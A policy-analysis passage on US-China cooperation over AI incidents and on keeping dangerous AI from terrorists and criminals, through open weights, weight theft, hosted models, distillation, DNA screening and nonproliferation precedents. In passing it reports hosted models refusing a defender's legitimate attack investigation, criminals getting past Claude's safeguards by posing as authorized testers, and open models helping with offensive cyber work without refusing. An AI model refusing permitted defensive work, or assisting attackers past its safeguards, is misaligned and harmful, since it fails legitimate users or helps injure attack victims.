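A related fear is that states would use the channel to excuse deliberate attacks by claiming "our agent malfunctioned." This resembles the Chinese complaint that military hotlines encourage recklessness, like seatbelts for speeders. But to use the excuse, the attacker must admit that the agent was its own, and covert operations usually depend on not admitting this. Each further "accident" would also be harder to believe. The excuse would be even less useful if both governments agreed that the owner of a runaway agent must stop it and help repair the damage, whatever the cause.

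China has a record of leaving calls unanswered, which suggests that either government might also cut off the channel to punish the other over an unrelated dispute. In 2021, a Chinese Defense Ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). Elmgren and Koh expect that China may likewise seek concessions in exchange for taking part in an AI channel. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal danger, so that neither can treat the channel as a favor to the other. A government that suspends the channel also stops receiving warnings, so it loses more than it would by canceling a meeting. But leaders angry enough to accept that loss could still suspend it, and the other government could then no longer tell whether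 they were silent to hide an incident or for political reasons.

War on the Rocks' *How to Stop the United States and China from Sliding into War* is more pessimistic about crisis tools in general. Drawing on simulations with former officials from both countries, it predicts that hotlines and similar measures will prove "woefully inadequate" in a major crisis, though it also calls them useful. This is a strong reason not to depend on a channel to prevent war, but a weaker reason to do without one for incidents outside a major crisis, such as a hospital intrusion.

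Speed is the hardest objection to answer. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, describes how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Such an exchange could be over before anyone typed a message, and Beijing would need still more time to agree on a reply.

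A hotline cannot stop the first automated exchange, but it may influence what people decide afterwards. In Jiang's proposal, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or "still under investigation", and the last requires no finding. Such a message helps only if a person makes the next decision. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. If both governments kept to that rule, a warning would be more likely to arrive before the most dangerous step.

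## How could non-state actors get dangerous AI, and what can block each route?

An incident channel deals with AI accidents after they happen. The "protocol" that Bessent announced in May 2026 aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, which requires earlier action. A group could download an open-weight model, steal a closed one, misuse a model that a company hosts, or train its own on rented computers.

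How much effort governments should put into blocking these routes depends on how much AI helps the people who would misuse it. The evidence differs between biology and hacking, and between beginners and skilled groups.

### How much AI helps a novice in a laboratory

Kyle Chan worried most that AI could guide a non-expert through making a pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to that. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could search the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The tasks modeled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of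 virus not known to cause disease, and nobody taught the participants how to do them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is too small to show an effect in either direction. But the AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

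The trial was careful, in that assessors judged the samples without knowing who had used AI, and the funders, who included the Frontier Model Forum, had no authority over the design. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and nobody is known to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one project.

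Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with extra protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The trial doesn't contradict that judgment, because its nine successes in total were too few to rule out such help.

Results from written tests are more alarming. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, found that models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, and on solving problems in laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap exists partly because an expert can recognize a wrong answer and knows what to ask next, while a novice often can't. If they are right, a terrorist group with one trained biologist might gain more from a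 model than a group with many amateurs. Few groups have a trained biologist, but those that do also start much closer to success.

### How much AI helps hackers

The evidence of harm is stronger in hacking, probably because a model can do much of the work itself. AISI tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks. One of the attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But the simulated networks have no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies more to poorly defended organizations than to banks.

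Developers have reached similar conclusions about their own models. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 after the model found previously unknown flaws in software. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

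Reports of AI-assisted attacks often mix criminals with government hackers. Those on ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model plan and carry out break-ins, are an example. The security company CrowdStrike found that a group it links to China had used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in under two weeks (iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*). Microsoft attributes another ARTEX campaign to a second China-aligned group. Neither campaign is evidence about non-state actors, but Google's researchers saw extortion gangs using ARTEX from late August 2026. CrowdStrike also thinks an individual based in China was probably behind ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

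CrowdStrike also studied four hacking groups that were active between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarizes a report in WIRED magazine, describes them by language: Chinese, Spanish and English, Indonesian, and Russian. Language alone doesn't rule out a government sponsor. The Spanish- and English-speaking group compromised at least 15 organizations and targeted Argentine health care. The Russian- and Indonesian-speaking groups showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets.

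These cases have no control group, so nobody knows how many of the break-ins would have happened without AI. They may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers could study the four groups only after all of them left their servers open to the web, and more careful criminals would be harder to find. Still, the less skilled groups broke into real systems, while most novices in the biology trial never completed the work even though they could consult expert-level models.

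### Downloading open weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their copies, so it has to act before release. It can test the model for dangerous abilities and then delay the release, withhold the weights, or remove some of those abilities before releasing the model.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. During that time, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Other Chinese developers went further that autumn. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models.

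A delay is only temporary, and Z.ai acknowledged that it cannot control how people use or modify the model once the weights are public. Safeguards inside the model offer little lasting protection. AISI's testers met almost no resistance from recent open-weight models (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In June, the month Z.ai released an earlier model, GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its limits (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)).

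Leaving material useful for attacks out of the training data is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the approach was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but not perfect. A skilled group could still train some of the ability into the model. A model that writes and repairs software well will also keep some ability to find flaws in software, and few developers would give up those coding skills.

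Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that each task cost $12.50 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower price, a gang could afford to attack many more small targets, such as clinics.

Withdrawing ARTEX after its release achieved little. Its developer took down the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

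### Stealing weights

Theft of a model's weights has the same consequences as an open release, but without the developer's consent. Strong security at the developer and at every partner that stores a copy can reduce the risk. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, listed 38 ways to attack weights and defined five levels of protection. The third level is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

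The third level is therefore the relevant goal for defending against non-state actors. Reaching it involves reducing the number of people with access, requiring a second person's approval for sensitive actions, and limiting how fast data can leave the network. Because frontier models are so large, slow transfers make a theft take longer and the thief easier to catch. Anthropic adopted controls like these in May 2025, but said they were not designed to stop state programs or the most sophisticated insiders.

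Trusted recipients can leak weights too. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. A company that shares a model with security partners can avoid this by hosting the model itself and letting partners send requests to it, as with GLM-5.3's controlled environments.

There is no publicly known case of a criminal or terrorist group stealing a frontier model's weights. One reason may be that good open-weight models are free. A thief would gain only the closed model's lead over them, which is a matter of months, and would still need expensive hardware to run it. Theft would become more attractive if Chinese developers stopped releasing their strongest models or if governments limited open weights. Governments that want such limits would therefore also need to raise security standards.

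### Misusing a hosted model

A company that hosts a model sees every request and can refuse it, close the account or withdraw the model. It can also check who its customers are, monitor how they use the model, and give the strongest version first to people it trusts. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

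Anthropic's release of Mythos is the best-known example of staged access. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would not release Mythos publicly and launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The project began with about 50 partners and had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None of the organizations was Chinese. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology.

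Three days later the US government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. A government can make a company switch off a hosted model within days, but it can't do the same to a model whose files thousands of people have already downloaded.

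Criminals still find ways to misuse closed models. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied used mostly versions of Claude, and often got past its safeguards by claiming to be doing authorized security testing. The claim works because genuine testers make the same requests, and a company that refuses them all also turns away defenders. This happened to Hugging Face in July, when American models refused to help it investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. It used GLM-5.2 instead.

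Customer checks can distinguish defenders from criminals better than the wording of a request can, because a hospital's security contractor can prove who employs it. But the checks take time for small firms and independent researchers, and a criminal may steal a verified customer's account. Monitoring can also miss attackers who spread their work across several companies. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from different providers, so each company might see only part of an attack.

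### Training or distilling a model on rented computers

Almost no non-state group could train a frontier model from scratch. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second and costs $2 an hour. The final training run would need about 4 million chip-hours and cost roughly $8 million, not counting data, staff and failed experiments. To finish in a month, the group would have to rent about 5,600 chips.

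A cloud provider would notice such a customer, and identity checks like those banks already run when they open accounts could establish who it was. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The department is not known to have issued a final rule.

The checks would miss cheaper ways to get a dangerous model. A group that adapts an open-weight model may need only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. If the fraction were a thousandth, the bill in the example would fall to about $8,000, which no provider would find unusual. The group might not need a cloud provider at all. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer hardware matched frontier models' performance within a year, as measured in August 2025.

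Another shortcut is distillation, in which the group would train its own model on answers collected from a hosted one. The hosting company is better placed to stop this than the cloud provider, because it can look for accounts that gather answers in bulk. Its safeguards also help, since a copier can learn little about dangerous subjects from a model that refuses to answer questions about them. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak results on the hardest exploits. If so, copying may transfer general skill better than the most dangerous abilities, but other differences in training could also explain the results. Most of the public argument about distillation concerns Chinese companies, and no terrorist or criminal group is known to have produced a frontier-level model this way.

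### Screening orders for DNA

Even with a model's help, someone who wanted to build a virus would normally need physical DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. These checks protect against misuse however the customer got access to an AI model, and even if they didn't use one.

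Many large suppliers screen voluntarily. A 2024 US framework required buyers using federal research money to order from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 executive order told officials to revise the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed legally requiring suppliers to screen. Until such requirements apply widely, a customer may be able to find a supplier that doesn't.

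AI can also make screening less reliable. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers then issued an update that caught most of those designs, but not all.

### What the law requires

| Route | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | No federal limit on publishing them | Duty to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models, open or closed | Draft export ban on some AI tools that could attack important targets |
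| Theft | No general federal standard; California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the same models | General cybersecurity law; no known standard for weights |
| Hosted models | Voluntary federal testing, plus export control orders in particular cases | The same duty to assess and reduce risks | Identity checks on users of services that generate synthetic content |
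| Rented computing power | 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign customers | No known AI-specific duty to check customers | Real-name registration for many online services |

MacCarthy and Schonander noted in July 2026 that the United States did not restrict open weights and that the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged them. In August, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*), although Axios reported that month that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models.

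American courts might treat publishing model weights as speech, which would make it harder to restrict by law. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes that question as unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) finds that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. They achieve little once the weights are public, because copies already exist abroad.

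The EU's AI Act sets binding risk duties for developers of the most powerful models. US federal law has no equivalent, though California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks from such models. Developers that follow a voluntary code explaining the EU's Act agree to protect model weights against insiders and outside non-state attackers. The code exempts any model less capable than one already available for download, which makes sense because attackers can get the better model for free.

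But the Act may not automatically cover the models that matter most here. It presumes that a model is powerful enough to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training took 58% of that for Kimi K2.5 and 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2, two of the stronger open-weight models of the winter of 2025–26. The European Commission can designate smaller models individually, but someone has to notice the risk first.

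China's position is changing fastest. In July Xi called for encouraging open source and, in the same speech, for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a decision to pursue both goals without yet settling how to balance them. In October the Commerce Ministry published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on overseas deployment. Because foreigners can download anything posted publicly, a strict export ban could in practice ban publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson link the developers' recent restraint to this proposal, but the draft was not yet law when they wrote in mid-November.

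### How long do limits on closed models last?

If closed models alone are restricted, the protection lasts until an open-weight model catches up. Researchers have measured that lag in several ways.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
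| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The figures don't show a steady trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the general gap as widening slightly, while AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks was narrowing. The latest cyber estimate comes from different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it does not prove that the gap has grown again.

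Several critics think the usual tests are misleading. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers can tune their models to them. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that the standard tests run models without the specialized software people actually use with them. Developers' own figures, however, can suggest a smaller gap. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known flaws, though Fable 5's safeguards against sensitive cyber requests may have lowered its score. A reasonable working estimate of the gap in hacking is four to seven months. Nobody has published an equally direct estimate for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

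Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, so a comparable open-weight model would arrive in early August with a four-month lag, or in early November with a seven-month lag. The four-month forecast seems to have been wrong. If Epoch counts from GLM-5.3's release in August, that model matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos. AISI had cautioned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The recent cuts to offensive abilities in Chinese models may further delay an open-weight model comparable to Mythos.

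Some defenders get less than the full period. Glasswing's first partners could start in April, but an organization that had to wait for Fable 5 in June would have had two months left under the shorter lag or five under the longer one. The version it got also restricted cyber questions.

Defenders could use the time to find software flaws before attackers can, with the help of the strongest models, and then repair them. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by 22 May, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*, but repairs have been slower. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports that under 1% had a fix by late May, though this figure is unconfirmed and covers only the first weeks. The software developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, considers getting fixes onto people's machines the hard part that remains.

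A fix can help attackers until it reaches users, because it shows them where the flaw was. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, in under ten hours. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public in the browser's source code but had not yet reached users. Software makers could therefore reduce this risk a good deal by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Hospitals and other slow-moving organizations could replace equipment that no longer receives updates, isolate what they can't replace, and check that they can restore their records from backups.

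### The case for open weights and the case for limits

Open-weight models have uses that hosted models cannot easily match. An organization can adapt the model to a narrow task and run it on its own machines, so that no patient records or trade secrets go to the developer. The provider cannot change or withdraw the organization's copy, whereas Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 in June. Some safety research also requires the weights, including part of AISI's own work on what happens inside models.

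Restrictions on open models also face political objections. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger is restrictions that would let governments control access to information and favor a few companies. The institute is libertarian and generally opposes such rules, but governments with other views also worry about depending on a few companies. Canada's 2026 AI strategy, for example, treats open source as an alternative to relying on a small number of proprietary systems, according to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). Companies that sell closed models also profit from rules against open ones, a point jyn makes about Anthropic while agreeing with the company's warning.

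The defensive argument is more contested. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that helped stop the July attack could fend off millions more. In The Next Web, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who could use an open model during an attack and most clinics don't.

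CrowdStrike's four groups relied mostly on Claude, which shows that closed models can be misused too and that a ban on open weights would not have stopped most of what they did. But Anthropic can close their accounts and improve its filters, while nobody can cut off or filter a DeepSeek model running on a criminal's own server. This difference will matter more as open models become more capable.

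Much of the case for open weights concerns models that are useful without being dangerous, and developers could still release those after testing. For the few that fail, a developer could publish a reduced version or withhold the weights until software makers have released the most urgent fixes. Z.ai's two-week delay in August, a short version of the second approach, gave the company time to warn organizations about flaws in their systems, but probably didn't give most hospitals enough time to install the fixes.

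## Can rival states keep AI from non-state actors together?

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, even as they prepared for war with each other. This is the best historical support for the idea that Washington and Beijing could jointly keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. But neither superpower had much to gain from spreading nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both gain customers and influence by spreading AI.

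### How the superpowers restricted nuclear exports

In August 1967, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva presented separate but identical drafts of what became the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Most countries that joined it promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. India did not join, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States.

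The test showed exporters how a civilian sale could lead to a weapon. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany began the London meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1978 guidelines include a "trigger list" of items, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, that members export only if the buyer accepts international inspection and promises not to use them for explosives. The guidelines are a political commitment that each government applies through its own export laws, so France could take part although it had not joined the NPT.

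The group also addressed the risk that a supplier that insisted on inspections would lose the sale to one that didn't. Once all the main suppliers required inspections, a buyer could no longer avoid them by switching from one of these suppliers to another.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains the wider regime as collusion between the superpowers, much as competing companies might collude to control a market. Each superpower stood to lose influence when a smaller country got the bomb, but a country threatened by one could turn to the other for protection, unless both refused to tolerate its program. In August 1977, for example, Moscow told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American reconnaissance confirmed the report, and South Africa abandoned the test under pressure from both superpowers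 and several European governments.

The superpowers colluded less when one of them needed the country's help with something else. The United States kept sending aid to Pakistan for most of the 1980s, despite evidence of its nuclear program, because Pakistan was helping to arm fighters against Soviet troops in Afghanistan.

### Resolution 1540

The suppliers' rules mainly concerned sales to governments. In February 2004 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted on television that he had passed on nuclear technology. His network of private middlemen had sold Libya, Iran and North Korea equipment for enriching uranium. It had ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia, which then had no comprehensive law on such exports.

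On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The United States and Russia both sponsored it, and China voted for it. It obliges every state to:

- give no support to non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them
- pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and against helping or financing them
- control the relevant materials by keeping account of them, guarding them and policing borders and exports

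The resolution is legally binding because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. A state cannot avoid it by declining to sign. Yet it required little of the great powers. It restricts private people and the trade that supplies them, does not limit national arsenals, and expressly leaves duties under existing weapons treaties unchanged. It required far more of small countries that had no export controls, and several of them objected that fifteen governments were making law for everyone else.

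The Security Council committee that oversees Resolution 1540 reviewed its implementation in 2009, 2016 and 2022. It found that states kept adding relevant laws, and by 2022 fewer than ten UN members had never submitted a report. Controls on biological materials lagged behind those on nuclear and chemical ones. The committee relies mostly on what states tell it and records which laws exist, not how well states enforce them. It has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. The resolution is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on a duty aimed at third parties, but much weaker evidence that such a duty keeps weapons from non-state actors.

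UN Security Council Resolution 1540 may already cover some AI misuse. It applies to technology on national control lists that someone could use to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government that added a model with dangerous biological skills to its list could argue that it now had a duty to control the model. The resolution does not cover hacking tools, where the evidence of AI-assisted harm is strongest.

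### What is harder to control about AI

Nuclear controls depend on scarcity. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, an inspector can discover the loss by weighing what is left. Someone who copies an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the theft. The thief can also make more copies at almost no cost.

Investigators had already faced this problem with Khan's network. They found digital plans for a nuclear weapon on computers belonging to the network's Swiss members. The Swiss government announced in 2008 that it had destroyed the files it held, but nobody could be sure how many copies existed. The plans were useless without enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas model weights need only computers to run, and smaller models can run on ordinary ones.

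Private companies develop and hold the most capable models. Cold War governments owned or closely licensed the nuclear industry, so when they promised to limit exports, they could largely make exporters comply. Washington could promise Beijing that it would restrict a type of model release, but no federal law lets it make American companies comply.

The third difference is that most uses of AI are civilian. A country can have electricity without enrichment equipment, but the skill that lets a model find flaws in software also makes it useful to programmers, so AI has no neat equivalent of a trigger list. Nuclear suppliers met a milder form of this problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had bought ordinary industrial equipment for its weapons program. In 1992 the suppliers adopted a second set of guidelines, for dual-use goods, under which governments judge each sale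 by its buyer and purpose. A company that hosts a model can judge its customers the same way, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot, because anyone can download them.

### When a shared interest is enough

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao lists AI's potential to "enable" terrorist organizations among the risks that neither China nor the U.S. can deal with alone. He hopes that shared dangers will lead the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers". Whether that would be enough depends on what each country gives up by holding back.

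In this example, which uses hypothetical numbers, two rival states can each develop a model that would help terrorists. If either state's model leaks, both states lose 10, and a second leak does no further damage. Open release counts as a leak. A state that restricts release loses 3 in business and research. The table shows the result for one state, depending on what its rival does.

| This state's choice | Rival restricts | Rival releases |
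|---|---|---|
| Restrict | −3 | −13 |
| Release, with no market gain | −10 | −10 |
| Release, with a gain of 8 for a sole releaser | −2 | −10 |

If releasing AI brings no market gain, a state that is sure its rival will restrict access prefers to do the same, because −3 is better than −10. A state that expects its rival to release would bear the burden of restrictions and suffer the leak anyway, so it releases too. Distrust alone can therefore leave both at −10. Reassurance is the remedy, and it can be imperfect, because restricting is the better choice whenever a state thinks its rival is more than 30% likely to restrict too.

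Now suppose that a state gains 8 in market share if it alone releases openly. Its result against a rival that restricts is −10 + 8 = −2, which is better than the −3 from mutual restraint. It prefers to release even if it is certain that its rival will restrict, so reassurance no longer helps. If both states have this incentive, both release and end at −10. If only one has it, the arrangement still fails, because the other has no reason to keep restrictions that don't prevent the leak.

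In this example, a narrower rule that prevented the same leak at a loss of 1 instead of 3 would make mutual restraint worth −1 and remove the temptation to release alone. A penalty larger than 1 for releasing alone would also remove it. Repetition may help too. If the states face the same choice with each new model, a state that releases alone gains 1 in the first round but loses 7 in every later round in which its rival stops restricting. The rival would notice an open release at once because it is public. It might not notice that the other state guards its weights badly, so poor security is harder to deter than open release.

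### Open models as exports

There is good evidence that open release helps AI companies win customers. Chinese open-weight models are growing in popularity, partly because customers can adapt them, according to a CNN report in WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Open release also helps Beijing win diplomatic support, because a promise to share AI is more convincing when anyone can download the models. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

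The US government sees the same advantage and wants to compete for it. In September, Bessent told Congress that developing more open-source AI in America was key to pushing back against China (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). If each government wants its own companies' open models to spread, an agreement to restrict them looks more like the second version of the example than the first.

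That conclusion applies to open models in general, though, and most of their commercial value comes from harmless work. A factory in Vietnam, for example, does not need a model that can hack into a power station. The Chinese developers who reduced their models' offensive cyber skills that autumn apparently thought they could do so without losing too many customers. A rule limited to the most dangerous abilities might therefore cost little enough for reassurance to work. It would still be costly where dangerous and valuable skills overlap, as they do in programming.

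### The dispute over distillation

American officials believe that Chinese companies owe part of their success to copying. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China-based entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He argued that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

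On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it (MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*). They described a gray market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that resell access to customers American companies exclude. Anthropic separately claimed that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

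China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique that companies around the world used, and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly and promised "resolute countermeasures" against any sanctions (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

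The two sides disagree less about whether Chinese companies use distillation than about how much of the companies' development it explains and whether it is theft. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, which found that the practice had spread from research into mainstream industry with Beijing's encouragement. The review also noted that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, which fits poorly with the advisory's claim that copying is the "critical core" of the companies' development. Using false accounts to get around a ban on Chinese customers is harder to defend as normal practice, and the Chinese ministry's reply did not address it.

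The dispute makes cooperation against criminals harder because each side can present its commercial demands as security measures. But it also exposes a problem for both countries, which is that a reseller who hides customers' identities can hide an extortion gang as easily as a laboratory. The advisory recommends that model providers and cloud companies share information to detect activity spread over many accounts, which could catch criminals who divide an attack among several models.

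American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

### Bessent and the French refrigerators

In October 2026, hackers got into internet-connected controllers in French supermarkets and set refrigerators to defrost until the food spoiled. The attacks hit about 700 supermarkets and France's public blood bank. On 12 November, Bessent said that the attackers had used a Chinese model and that Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails (The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*). A week later, he told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models (Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*).

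The broader claim is wrong, because the four hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied relied mostly on American models. For the French case, Bessent offered no public technical evidence, as the Chinese academic Hu Qimu pointed out in a state-run newspaper (Yin (2026), in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*). American agencies may have unpublished evidence, so the claim could still be true. Even if it is, the model's openness matters more than its nationality. Users can also train the safeguards out of American open-weight models, and Bessent had asked for more of these models two months earlier.

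Accusations of this kind also make cooperation harder. Beijing is unlikely to admit that a criminal used a Chinese model if it expects the admission to be used as an argument against Chinese technology. Chinese authorities have made similar accusations about American technology. They reported what they called a backdoor in Claude in the country's official vulnerability database, and Alibaba then barred its staff from using the model (Xiao).

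### Chips and rented computers

American chip controls treat China as a threat and are meant to slow its AI development, while controls on non-state access need its cooperation. In practice the two policies overlap, because both depend on knowing who is using powerful computers.

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on remote access to chips. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need American licenses for advanced chips, and the rules also target overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

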